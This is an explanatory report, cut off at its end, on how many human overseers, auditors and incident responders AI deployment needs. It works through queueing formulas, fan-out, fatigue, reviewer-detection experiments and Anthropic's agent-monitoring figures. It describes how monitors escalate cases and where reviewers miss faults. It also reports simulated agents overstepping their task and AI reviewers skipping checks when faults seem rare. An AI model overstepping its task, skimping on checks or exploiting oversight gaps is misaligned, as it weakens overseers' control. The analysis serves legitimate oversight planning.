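# How many oversight staff, auditors and incident responders AI deployment requires, and why estimates fall short

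## The three kinds of staff and how a staffing estimate is built

Companies and public bodies that use artificial intelligence (AI) also employ people to keep watch over it. Some check the systems' output day by day, some inspect a system or its maker from outside, and some deal with accidents and attacks. Planners can estimate how many of these people an organisation needs with arithmetic similar to that used to staff a control room or a hospital ward. The inputs are harder to obtain, because the volume of AI activity changes quickly and companies seldom publish how much of it reaches a person.

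### What each group does

Oversight staff review, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does while it is in use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation must assign and train people and give them the means to intervene, so a colleague who happens to notice a mistake does not count. The definition covers a radiologist who corrects an error in one patient's AI-generated report, and also slower work, such as that of a system designer who watches for a gradual loss of accuracy over many cases and eventually retrains the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concentrates on real-time review, because a person can then still step in before the output takes effect. The choice of definition changes the count, since a hospital that includes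 the designer will report more oversight staff than one that includes only the radiologists. Demand for real-time review depends on the volume of AI activity, so doubling the number of scans roughly doubles the number of reports to check.

An auditor is independent of the developer and the user, checks a system or an organisation against stated criteria, and reports the result. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this when it reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raised no issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence, but judged that the argument missed the possibility that AI might speed up AI research substantially before it could fully automate it. METR later studied how fast Anthropic develops its systems by examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to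 ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That study measured speed more than it tested compliance, so it only partly fits the definition of an audit, but it took much the same labour.

Demand for auditors depends on how many systems or firms an audit regime covers and how often each is reviewed. The number of agents matters less. A firm with 30,000 agents may need a longer audit than a firm with 300, but hardly one a hundred times as long. Demand also depends a good deal on the form of the audit, because evaluators who stay inside a company fill standing posts, whereas an annual review occupies a team for some weeks. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own employees.

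Incident responders detect, contain, investigate and report harmful or unauthorised events. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, by Abdullahi, describes a service that Anthropic opened to business customers on 23 November 2026. The service's software looks for misuse that an attacker has spread over many requests and opens a file on each suspicion. Anthropic cannot see the underlying prompts and responses, so the customer's security team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back, which adds to the need for responders. How many responders the customer needs depends on how often incidents happen and how large they are.

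### The basic formula

For oversight staff the usual starting point is one line:

staff needed = cases a year × escalation rate × handling time ÷ productive hours per person

A case is one action or output of the system. The escalation rate is the share of cases that go to a person, and the handling time is the average time a person spends on each of those cases. Productive hours are the working hours left in a year after leave, sickness and training. The result is in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is a year's work by one full-time employee or two half-time employees.

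A hypothetical benefits office uses an AI system to process a million applications a year. The office estimates that the system will escalate 4% of them and that a caseworker will need 20 minutes for each. That makes 40,000 cases and 13,333 hours of work, or 7.8 FTE at 1,700 productive hours per caseworker. If the true escalation rate is 6% and the true handling time is 30 minutes, both are 50% higher than estimated. These errors multiply, so the office needs 17.6 FTE, more than twice the plan.

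The escalation rate is the easiest of these inputs to get wrong, partly because it counts only the cases the system refers to people, which may not include every case they ought to see. The EDPS paper identifies as a flawed assumption the belief that automated systems will hand over control in unusual situations. In the paper's example, a welfare system should alert an operator when income records conflict with declared income, but it will do so only if someone has built in a mechanism for it. Without that mechanism, these cases don't reach the operator, so the escalation rate is low and the office looks well staffed.

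Published rates also use different denominators. A vendor's blog post, *How We Decide When an Agent Hands Off to a Human*, reports that the software company Salesforce resolved seven in ten chats without a person and escalated 32%. These figures add up to more than 100% because Salesforce measured them on different bases. The post is weak evidence about how often agents escalate, but its warning about denominators is sound, because a planner who multiplies a rate by the wrong total will get the wrong headcount even if both numbers are accurate.

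For auditors, the first two terms become the number of systems and the number of audits each receives in a year. If a regulator wants 200 systems audited annually and each audit takes five people two 40-hour weeks, the total is 80,000 hours, or about 47 FTE. For incident responders, the formula uses incidents per year and hours per incident. Twelve incidents at 500 hours each come to 6,000 hours, or 3.5 FTE.

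All these versions produce an annual average. It leaves out waiting times and surges, for which workload models add a margin. Using it also means assuming that a person who spends 20 minutes on a case will catch what is wrong with it, which experiments would have to test.

### Posts that someone must fill at all hours

A 40-hour week is 2,080 paid hours a year. Leave, public holidays, sickness and training might take 47 working days of that, which leaves about 1,700 hours, an average of 32.7 a week. The 1,700 figure is an assumption. If meetings and record-keeping leave only 1,400 hours for cases, the same workload needs 21% more people.

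The 32.7-hour figure matters most for posts that must be filled around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so each such post needs 168 ÷ 32.7, or about 5.1, employees. This number is called the relief factor. A planner who divides by the 40 contracted hours instead gets 4.2 and ends up almost one employee short for every post.

Round-the-clock cover can require far more staff than the workload does. An incident desk with 500 cases a year at two hours each has 1,000 hours of work, or 0.6 FTE. If someone has to be at the desk whenever a case comes in, the organisation needs 5.1 employees, nearly nine times as many, and they will spend most of their shifts waiting or on other tasks. An on-call rota costs less, but responders take longer to start. Planners therefore have to calculate the staff needed for the workload and for cover, and use the larger number.

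### One company's figures

In September 2026 Anthropic published data on its own use of Claude that can be used to try the formula on a real deployment. In August the company was running about 30,000 AI agents at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. (An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line.) An automatic monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000. A separate monitor analyses the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. The 50 or so with the highest priority each week go to a person.

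The table converts these numbers into staff, treating August as a typical month. It also assumes 15 minutes a case and 1,700 productive hours, neither of which comes from Anthropic.

| What people would read | Cases a year | Staff needed (FTE) |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent decision | over 12 billion | about 1.8 million |
| Every transcript the later monitor flags | 5.2 million | about 765 |
| Every action the first monitor blocks | about 255,000 | about 38 |
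| The 50 highest-priority cases a week | 2,600 | about 0.4 |

Nobody proposes staffing at the level in the top row. The useful comparison is between 765 and 0.4 FTE, the staff needed for the same stream of flagged transcripts before and after a second round of automated review. That second round sends one transcript in 2,000 to the desk. If it sent one in 200, the desk would need ten times the staff, even with the same number of agents. Handling time has a similar effect. Fifteen minutes is probably too little for the most serious cases of the week, and if each took two eight-hour days, the bottom row would rise from 0.4 to about 24 FTE.

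The denominator problem also arises here, because "the escalation rate" could mean the share of flagged transcripts that reaches a person or the share of all records that does. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) puts the later monitor's rate at one to two cases per 1,000. If that rate and the 100,000 weekly flags describe the same thing, the monitor checks roughly 50 to 100 million records a week. The share that reaches a person is 0.05% of flagged transcripts, which would be about one in every one to two million records.

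Anthropic measured all of this itself, and the 50 cases are far from all of its oversight work. Mint reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. On Anthropic's scale, "led" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Those supervisors are part-time oversight staff, because they review and correct an AI system in use, but a count of dedicated oversight posts would miss their hours. The share was below 1% in February, so a staffing plan based on that month's volume would have been badly out of date by the summer.

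### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures proportionate to each system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. *EU AI Act human oversight* notes that Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Training time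 comes out of the 1,700 hours, so this duty slightly raises the number of people needed.

Article 14 specifies a number of staff in only one case. When a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as a face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer may act on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. The requirement doubles the handling time for each match. A site that has to confirm matches at any hour needs two posts staffed around the clock, which takes about ten employees, however few matches there are.

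The number also depends on what "effectively" means, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting clear standards as an open challenge. If one hospital allowed a radiologist two minutes for each AI report and another allowed ten, their estimates would differ fivefold under the same legal article, and there is no agreed test to determine which is right.

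Employers have some time left to decide. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed these duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to *Article 113 entry into force and application*.

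### Staff needed, posts funded and people in post

The formula estimates how many staff are needed, the budget sets how many posts are funded, and the payroll shows how many people are in post on a given day. Suppose the benefits office needs 7.8 FTE, has money for 6 and employs 5. Its vacancy gap, the difference between posts funded and people in post, is 1, and its shortfall against need is 2.8. If the pessimistic inputs are correct, need rises to 17.6 and the shortfall to 12.6, while the vacancy gap is still 1. In that case, the office could fill its vacancy and report that it was fully staffed with only about a third of the people the work requires.

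Reports conflate these quantities partly because people in post are easy to count, while need has to be estimated with a model that somebody must build and defend. A public body asking for money also has a motive to state its need as whatever it thinks the treasury will grant. Counting is harder still because many of the people who do this work have another main job. Andrews, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, quotes the director of data ethics at the telecoms company TELUS, who says the work has room for people in adjacent roles such as privacy professionals. A survey that counts each of them as full-time overstates the workforce, and one that looks only for AI job titles leaves them out.

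A harder problem is that a team's size can affect how much work it appears to have. Anthropic's 50 weekly cases are the top of a ranking, and where to cut off a ranking depends partly on how much people have time to read. A team that clears its queue every week may have enough staff, or a manager may have set the cutoff so that the queue fits the team. Because the number of cleared cases is the same either way, an organisation would have to have people review a random sample of cases below the cutoff and count how many needed attention to tell which is true.

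## Workload and queueing models

An estimate based on average workload can get the hours of work right and still give too few people, because cases don't always arrive just as reviewers become free. Sometimes several reviewers are idle, and at other times a queue forms. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the number of extra people needed to keep that queue short. Most of the staffing research concerns telephone call centres. Escalated AI cases resemble calls in some ways but violate several assumptions of the standard model, mostly in ways that increase the staff needed.

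### From hours of work to people on duty

Suppose a company's AI agents take 100,000 actions a day, spread evenly around the clock. The system escalates 1% of them to reviewers, who spend six minutes on each. That makes 1,000 cases and 100 hours of review a day, or 36,500 hours a year. At 1,700 productive hours per person, the basic formula gives 21.5 FTE, or about 22 employees.

With a relief factor of 5.1, 22 employees can keep an average of 4.3 people on duty. An average of 41.7 cases arrive each hour, and each occupies someone for a tenth of an hour. Multiplying the two gives an offered load of 4.17, the average number of people kept busy. The 4.3 people on duty would therefore have to spend 97% of their time on cases. Whenever a few more cases than usual came in, a queue would form, and the staff would have almost no spare time to clear it.

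Planners usually add a margin equal to the square root of the load, or some multiple of it:

people on duty = offered load + β × √(offered load)

The planner chooses the factor β according to how much protection they want, often starting with 1. The rule uses a square root because, when cases arrive independently, the number in a given period varies around its average with a standard deviation equal to the square root of that average. *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty* (Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi, 2010) traces the rule to work that the telephone engineer A. K. Erlang published in 1917.

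In the example, the square root of 4.17 is 2.04, so the rule gives 6.2 people. The company has to round up to 7 people on duty, which takes about 36 employees, roughly two-thirds more than the average workload alone would require for the same 1,000 cases a day.

### The Erlang C model

The square-root rule is a shortcut for an older formula, Erlang C, which gives the probability that a new case has to wait. *Staffing Large Service Systems Under Arrival-rate Uncertainty* (2013) uses a form of the model in which all cases join one queue and staff take them in order of arrival. The model assumes that cases arrive independently at a known average rate and that handling times vary randomly around a steady mean. *Many Server Queueing Models with Heterogeneous Servers and Parameter Uncertainty* (2018) notes that the model also assumes only one type of call, only one type of server, and that every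 caller waits until someone answers.

With A for the offered load and N for the number of people on duty, the formula is:

probability of waiting = T ÷ (S + T)

S = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!

T = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A)

S is the combined weight of the situations in which at least one person is free, and T is the combined weight of those in which everybody is busy. For a load (A) of 4.17 and 7 people (N), S is 56.2 and T is 10.7, so 16% of cases wait. The average wait across all cases is the probability of waiting multiplied by the handling time and divided by N − A, or about 20 seconds.

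The table applies the same calculation to other numbers of people on duty.

| People on duty | Share of time busy | Cases that wait | Average wait | Employees needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 62% | 4.5 minutes | 26 |
| 6 | 69% | 33% | 1.1 minutes | 31 |
| 7 | 60% | 16% | 20 seconds | 36 |
| 9 | 46% | 3% | 2 seconds | 46 |

The company therefore needs 36 employees only to meet a particular standard of service, and could manage with 26 if it accepted an average wait of four and a half minutes. Whether that wait is acceptable depends on what the agent does in the meantime. If the agent stops until someone approves its action, the company loses some time, but if it carries on, a harmful action may continue for as long as the case is in the queue.

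Five people on duty also leave no room for absence. If one is ill, the remaining four can review 40 cases an hour while 41.7 arrive, and the queue grows until someone else comes in. The relief factor allows for sickness over a whole year, but a replacement may still not be available on a particular night. For this reason, Whitt (2005), in *Staffing a Call Center with Uncertain Arrival Rate and Absenteeism*, treats both the number of calls and the share of scheduled staff who turn up as random.

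As the load grows and the planner keeps adding staff by the square-root rule, the chance of waiting approaches a fixed value that depends only on β, about 22% when β is 1 and 3% when β is 2. D'Auria (2011) discusses this limit in *A short note on the monotonicity of the Erlang C formula*. A desk with a load of 4 is too small for the limit to be accurate, so a planner should use the full Erlang C formula there.

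Assuming that cases arrive evenly is another simplification. Suppose that 70% of them arrive during an eight-hour working day. The daytime load is then 8.75, more than seven people can handle, and about 140 cases would be waiting by the end of the day. The evening staff would need almost three hours to clear them. Whitt recommends treating each short period, such as half an hour, as a separate staffing problem. Applying the rule to day and night separately gives 12 people by day and 4 at night. This takes slightly fewer staff hours than having 7 on duty throughout, so in this case the company could solve the problem by changing the rota, without hiring anyone.

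### Why staff rise more slowly than cases

If the escalation rate rises from 1% to 3%, the company has 3,000 cases a day and an offered load of 12.5. The rule gives just over 16 people on duty, which rounds up to 17 and requires about 87 employees. Demand triples, but the number on duty is only about 2.4 times as large. Rounding explains part of the difference (without it the ratio is 2.6), and pooling explains the rest. In a larger group, when one reviewer is busy, another is more likely to be free. The share of cases that wait is almost unchanged, at 17%.

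Pooling saves staff by reducing reviewers' idle time. Each of the 17 people on duty at the larger desk is busy 74% of the time, compared with 60% at the smaller desk. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people supervising machines performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. A company that adopted 70% as a ceiling would need 18 people at the larger desk. At still higher volumes, the ceiling would determine the number of staff, and the savings from pooling would stop.

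Pooling also works only if any reviewer can take any case. Suppose the 1,000 daily cases divide equally into legal, medical, financial and security questions, and each kind needs its own specialists. Each group of specialists has a load of 1.04 and needs 3 people on duty by the same rule, so the company needs 12 on duty, or about 62 employees. Applying the formula to the total caseload would give an estimate of 36 employees. Specialisation on this scale affects the staffing estimate more than moderate errors in the escalation rate do.

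### Surges

The square-root margin covers only chance variation. With an average of 41.7 cases an hour, the standard deviation is about 6.5, so an hour with 50 cases is ordinary and one with 65 is rare. If cases arrive independently, an hour with 417 cases, which is 58 standard deviations above the average, would essentially never happen.

AI agents probably violate the independence assumption more badly than any other. Bank customers mostly call for separate reasons, but a company's agents may all be copies of one model and use the same tools. A faulty update or a change to a website they all visit can then make them fail together.

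Suppose arrivals rise tenfold for one hour. The seven people on duty clear 70 cases while 417 arrive, which leaves 347 unreviewed. When arrivals return to normal, the team can clear only 28 cases an hour beyond the new ones, so the backlog takes about 12 hours to clear. If the staff work in order of arrival, the last case of the surge waits about five hours. In all, more than 900 cases wait, and over half of them arrive after the surge has ended.

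Recovery time depends on spare capacity, so it is very sensitive to staffing. With five people on duty, the spare capacity is 8 cases an hour and the same surge takes 44 hours to clear. The two extra people seem unnecessary on an ordinary day, but they shorten the recovery by almost three-quarters. Recovery time also depends on the length of the surge. A three-hour surge leaves 1,040 cases, which a team of seven needs a further day and a half to clear.

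The company would need at least 42 people on duty to keep up during the surge, or about 216 employees to keep that many on duty permanently. It would make more sense to bring in temporary help, since ten trained people joining the seven when the surge ended would help them clear the backlog in under three hours. *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing* (2014) analyses a similar arrangement, in which a call centre combines square-root staffing with a threshold for sending calls to an outside contractor. For AI oversight, the contractor's staff would need access to the systems and practice in judging the cases before the surge.

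Unlike a call centre, a company that runs agents can stop the source of its cases. If it paused the agents after the surge, seven people could clear the backlog in about five hours, but the agents would do no work in that time. For a system that handles emergency calls or hospital admissions, a pause could do more harm than the backlog.

### Staffing when the average itself is uncertain

Erlang C also assumes that the average arrival rate is known, which it seldom is for new AI systems. Forecasting is difficult even in call centres with a year of records. Bassamboo and colleagues examined calls to a European retail bank between 8 and 10 in the morning. The average for each weekday was between 767 and 943 calls. Chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 3.5% of the average, but the actual figure was between 22% and 34%, probably because the underlying rate differed from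 week to week.

The same paper gives a test for whether forecast error or ordinary chance matters more. A planner divides the standard deviation of the arrival rate by its mean to get the coefficient of variation, then compares it with 1 ÷ √(offered load). If the coefficient is larger, forecast error dominates and the square-root margin adds little. At a load of 4.17 the threshold is 49%, so ordinary chance matters more for a small desk unless its forecast is very poor. At a load of 417 the threshold is 5%, and few forecasts of AI activity are likely to be that accurate.

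Suppose the planner in the example considers escalation rates of 1%, 2% and 3% equally likely. The load then averages 8.3, with a coefficient of variation of 41%. This is above the 35% threshold, so forecast uncertainty is already the larger problem. The mathematical results apply to large systems and are only a rough guide for a desk of this size.

Where forecast error dominates, Bassamboo and colleagues recommend a calculation that economists use for a newspaper seller who has to buy copies before knowing the day's demand. The planner chooses the number of staff so that

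probability that the load exceeds staff = cost of one more person ÷ cost of being one person short

In their numerical examples, one more person costs a quarter as much as being one short, so the planner should have enough people to cover the load three times out of four. For a load that could lie anywhere between 50 and 100, this rule gives 87 people. The exact optimum, which takes a long numerical search to find, is 89. When the load is known to be 75, the optimum is 83, so not knowing the load adds six people, or about 7%.

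In Whitt's main example, the load is 100, 110 or 120 with equal probability, and the most profitable number of staff is 126. Planning for the highest load alone would give 132. When he widened the range to between 90 and 130, the best attainable return fell from 17.0 to 10.4. He nevertheless judged the effect of uncertainty on staffing levels in his examples "not too great". The return fell more slowly above the most profitable staffing level than below it, so it was safer to have a few people too many than too few.

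This is reassuring for call centres, but it may not carry over to AI oversight, for two reasons. First, Whitt's main example varies the load by 9% in either direction, while the escalation rates considered here differ threefold. Second, some callers in both papers hang up when the queue gets long, which keeps it from growing without limit, but an escalated case stays until someone deals with it. Whitt points out that without hang-ups the model has no stable state when arrivals exceed capacity, and the long-run average cost is infinite.

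In the newspaper seller's formula, the cost of having too few staff includes the cost of waiting, which rises with the time callers are prepared to wait. If cases stay in the queue until someone handles them, that cost has no limit, and the formula recommends enough staff for the highest load the planner thinks possible. In the example, this means staffing for a 3% escalation rate even if the best guess is 1%. Taken literally, this advice is too strict, because a company can hire or reassign people within a few months if the higher rate occurs. It could reasonably start with closer to 7 people on duty than 17, provided it has a way to add staff quickly.

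Some systems do have an equivalent of a caller hanging up, a time limit after which the software either cancels the action or lets it go ahead. Both outcomes keep the queue short. But if the action goes ahead, nobody has reviewed it, and a planner who looks only at waiting times will conclude that the desk has enough staff.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Some oversight staff supervise their own set of agents, rather than working from a shared queue, and step in when one needs help. The relevant measure for them is fan-out, the number of robots or agents one person can supervise at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich derive fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then spends bringing it back to acceptable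 performance, which they treat more broadly as interaction effort.

One robot takes up a share of the person's attention equal to interaction time divided by the sum of the two times. Fan-out is the inverse of that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

An agent that can run for 30 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of help takes up a quarter of someone's time, so one person can handle four (a fan-out of 4). Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, use a timeline to explain the "plus one" in the fan-out formula (here, 30/10 + 1). While the first robot runs unattended, the person has time to help three others, which makes four.

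If the example company's 100,000 daily actions come from 500 agents, each agent takes 200 actions a day and escalates two of them, so it runs for 714 minutes between six-minute interactions. The formula gives a fan-out of 120, so 500 agents need 4.17 people, which is exactly the offered load. Fan-out is therefore equivalent to the average-workload calculation and has the same weakness, since it assumes that agents need help one at a time. The square-root rule gives 7 people, who each supervise about 71 agents.

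Crandall and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. For a mixed team, they propose testing whether each robot can wait while the person helps all the others. For example, one agent might be able to run for 10 minutes and need 1 minute of help, while another can run for an hour and needs 12 minutes. Together they occupy only about a quarter of the supervisor's time, but the first agent can't safely wait 12 minutes while the second gets help, so one person can't supervise both to the required standard.

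Neglect time depends on the level of performance the planner chooses to accept. A lower level allows longer neglect and a higher fan-out, so two companies with identical agents could report very different figures without either having miscalculated. Olsen and Goodrich add that a designer can lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, which doesn't help if the aim is to finish a task quickly.

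The two times also affect each other. In one of Olsen and Goodrich's examples, a robot given instructions in formal logic can work alone for long periods, but writing the instructions takes so long that the person gains nothing. AI agents may have a similar problem when a person checks their work afterwards. If an agent works unattended for twice as long and leaves a record that takes twice as long to check, the fan-out stays the same. Interaction effort also rises with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing.

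Cummings and Mitchell revised the formula to include the time that machines spend waiting for a person:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time in this version includes time in a queue while the operator helps another machine, and time before the operator notices a problem, which they attribute to a loss of situation awareness. The time the operator spends working out what to do is already part of interaction time.

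These delays were measured in a simulation where 12 participants each supervised four unmanned aircraft on a bombing mission. Participants had one of four levels of automated support, from a table of scheduled events to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Waits in the queue averaged 35 seconds, and failures to notice a problem averaged 264 seconds. In the busier of two scenarios, including the delays reduced the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on the type of support, with the smallest reduction for the most automated system.

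One of the intermediate systems did worst. It predicted periods of high workload and suggested schedule changes, and participants spent so much time acting on its suggestions that they neglected the aircraft. With three participants for each type of support, the exact percentages are unreliable. The finding about attention is more useful because Erlang C leaves this effect out. In that model, a free person starts on a case as soon as it arrives, so a desk with enough staff has almost no delay.

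How much this matters for AI oversight depends on how cases reach people. A named reviewer who receives an alert for each case has little need to watch for problems. Someone who must spot problems on a screen of running agents is much closer to the position of the participants in the simulation. If such a person took an average of six minutes to notice each problem in the example, the revised fan-out would be about 60 instead of 120, and the 500 agents would need 8.3 people before any allowance for chance. The revised formula counts waiting time as time the supervisor spent working, so it may exaggerate the effect for agents that simply pause. Cummings and Mitchell present it as an upper limit rather than a precise prediction.

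*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) gives another reason why the estimates are too high. It distinguishes how long a robot can operate alone from how long its supervisor believes it can. A supervisor who underestimates an agent checks on it too often, and one who overestimates it leaves it stuck or off course. In the paper's study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated the number of robots one person could supervise, and the paper's new model predicts a larger shortfall the further the supervisor's estimate is from the truth. This matters for AI agents because a supervisor's sense of what an agent can do may be out of date after each new model release.

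### Models in which reviewers tire

All the calculations so far treat a person's fiftieth case of the day like the first. Research on "learning to defer", in which software decides whether the AI or a person should handle each case, has usually done the same. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system called FALCON that counts the cases already sent to the person. It learns to assign each new case based on that count and the case itself, while keeping the person's total within set limits. On four image datasets, FALCON was more accurate than methods that ignore fatigue when both sent the same share of cases to a person.

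Zhang and colleagues model a person's accuracy as rising during a short warm-up, peaking, and then declining along an S-shaped curve to a floor. In one of the three curves they plot, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after a twentieth of the session and eventually falls to 70%. The other two start at 80%. One peaks at 95% and falls to 50%, and the other peaks at 90% and falls to 60%.

These curves can be applied to the oversight desk if we assume a session is 100 cases long. On an ordinary day, each of the seven people on duty reviews about 48 cases in an eight-hour shift and, depending on the curve, gets four to six wrong. After the one-hour surge, the next shift works without a break to clear the backlog, and each person reviews 80 cases and gets 13 to 18 wrong. The workload rises by two-thirds but errors roughly triple, because all the additional cases come when people are already tired.

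Fatigue may also reduce speed, which FALCON leaves out. If the average handling time rose from six minutes to seven during and after the surge, seven people would clear 60 cases an hour instead of 70, and recovery would take more than 19 hours instead of 12. A surge that tires staff can therefore prolong its own backlog. Erlang C excludes this effect because it assumes that people work at the same average speed however long the queue is.

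Zhang and colleagues took the shape of the curve from psychological research and simulated the person's answers. The simulated person doesn't recover during a session, even after a lunch break. The oversight desk figures depend heavily on the assumed session length. If the first curve extends over 200 cases instead of 100, errors in the busy shift fall from 13 per person to about 4. This choice affects the estimate more than the surge does, and the model can't be used to determine which length is right for a particular group of reviewers.

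## Experiments on how much one person can oversee

The staffing formulas count a case as dealt with once someone has spent the handling time on it, whether or not that person notices what is wrong. Experimenters can measure how often reviewers notice faults, because they know which outputs are faulty. In two recent experiments on AI agents, reviewers typically let through 40% or more of the faults in the outputs they reviewed. To catch more faults, an organisation can allow more time per case, put more reviewers on each case or shorten shifts. The experiments give some idea of how much extra time and extra reviewers would help, but almost none of how much shorter shifts would.

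### Time per review and share of faults caught

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated personal assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions belonged to the assigned task, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group had to approve or deny every action. Another saw only the ten actions that an AI model had escalated, which included all seven that went beyond the task.

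The second group got 44% fewer prompts but spent only 16% less time on them, because each prompt took about 12 seconds instead of 8. The filter had probably removed the cases that people decide fastest. Escalation rate and handling time are therefore not independent, so a planner who halves the escalation rate but assumes the same handling time will underestimate the staff needed.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied a slower kind of review. Twelve employees of a large technology firm judged whether a web-browsing agent had answered research questions correctly. Each saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and could consult the agent's record of its steps and the web. They used the agent's standard display for four answers and, for the other four, a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions,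 with links to the evidence.

| What people reviewed | Reviewers | Average time per case | Faults stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action of a simulated assistant | 34 | 8 seconds | 60% |
| Only the actions an AI model escalated | 44 | 12 seconds | 54% |
| A web agent's answer, standard display | 12 | 3 min 53 s | 54% |
| A web agent's answer, new interface | the same 12 | 3 min 41 s | 54% |

The two experiments imply very different workloads. At 1,000 cases a day, spending eight seconds on each case would require about half a full-time job, while spending just under four minutes would require 14 full-time jobs. The experiments don't show that the shorter reviews are as good as the longer ones, because judging whether an assistant should buy a lounge pass is much easier than checking a research answer.

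Yan's experiment also counted some debatable actions as faults. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but many people would welcome. Without that action, the group's blocking rate rises from 60% to 68%. The participants were paid $10 for about 11 minutes and had no real money or messages at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own accounts.

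The web agent's mistakes were real. In an earlier study with the same agent, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of twelve attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Such mistakes are hard to see because the rest of the work looks sensible. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

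More time might not have helped participants much. With the standard display, people who missed a wrong answer had spent an average of 252 seconds on it, compared with 271 for people who caught one. They were not simply rushing. But participants had a soft limit of five minutes, so the experiment can't show what half an hour would achieve.

The other obvious remedy is to assign more reviewers to each case. If each catches 54% of faults independently and any one of them can stop a case, two reviewers catch 79% and three catch 90%. Three reviewers per case would triple the offered load. For the oversight desk in the previous section, this has the same effect as raising the escalation rate from 1% to 3%, and the desk would need 87 employees instead of 36.

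This calculation is optimistic because reviewers who are all persuaded by the same plausible process will miss the same faults, so the third person adds less than calculated. Adding reviewers also increases false alarms. With the standard display, participants rejected 2 of 24 correct answers. If three people each rejected correct answers at that rate and any one of them could stop a case, they would reject 23% of the agent's correct work.

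### Rare faults

Half the research answers were wrong, as were 39% of the assistant's actions. Faults in a working system are usually much rarer. Anthropic's automatic monitor, for example, blocked about one agent decision in 47,000. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this effect among annotators, who missed a larger share of positive cases when those cases were rarer. In one of the studies, when 10% of cases were positive, individuals missed more than half of the positive cases. Combining several people's judgements did not reduce misses in that condition, although it reduced errors in almost every other condition.

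If each annotator misses 55% of the faults and they err independently, a majority vote of three misses 57% and a majority vote of five misses 59%, so adding people makes detection slightly worse. If any one of three can raise the alarm, they miss only 17%. But if each also has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the three together wrongly stop 14% of harmless cases, or 128 out of 900, compared with 45 for one annotator. The rule for combining judgements therefore matters as much as the number of reviewers per case, and a planner has to choose it before calculating how many staff are needed.

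One explanation for the effect is that careful checking is less worthwhile when there are few faults to find. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test of this idea on AI reviewers checking AI drafts. When a prompt truthfully gave a lower rate of faulty drafts, the reviewers made fewer checks, on average about one and a half fewer each time the rate halved. But almost every reviewer checked either nothing or everything, switching at roughly the point where the costs in the prompt broke even. People would probably switch less abruptly, but they may well follow the same incentive.

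If the prevalence effect applies to agent oversight, a more cautious escalation rule makes faults harder to spot as well as adding handling time, because most of the extra cases it sends to people are harmless. Yan's results don't support this. Faults made up 70% of the escalated actions and 39% of the full list, yet the group that saw the escalated actions blocked no more of the faults. Ten or eighteen prompts may be too few for people to form an expectation of how common faults are, so the question remains open for reviewers who see hundreds of cases a week.

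### Several agents at once

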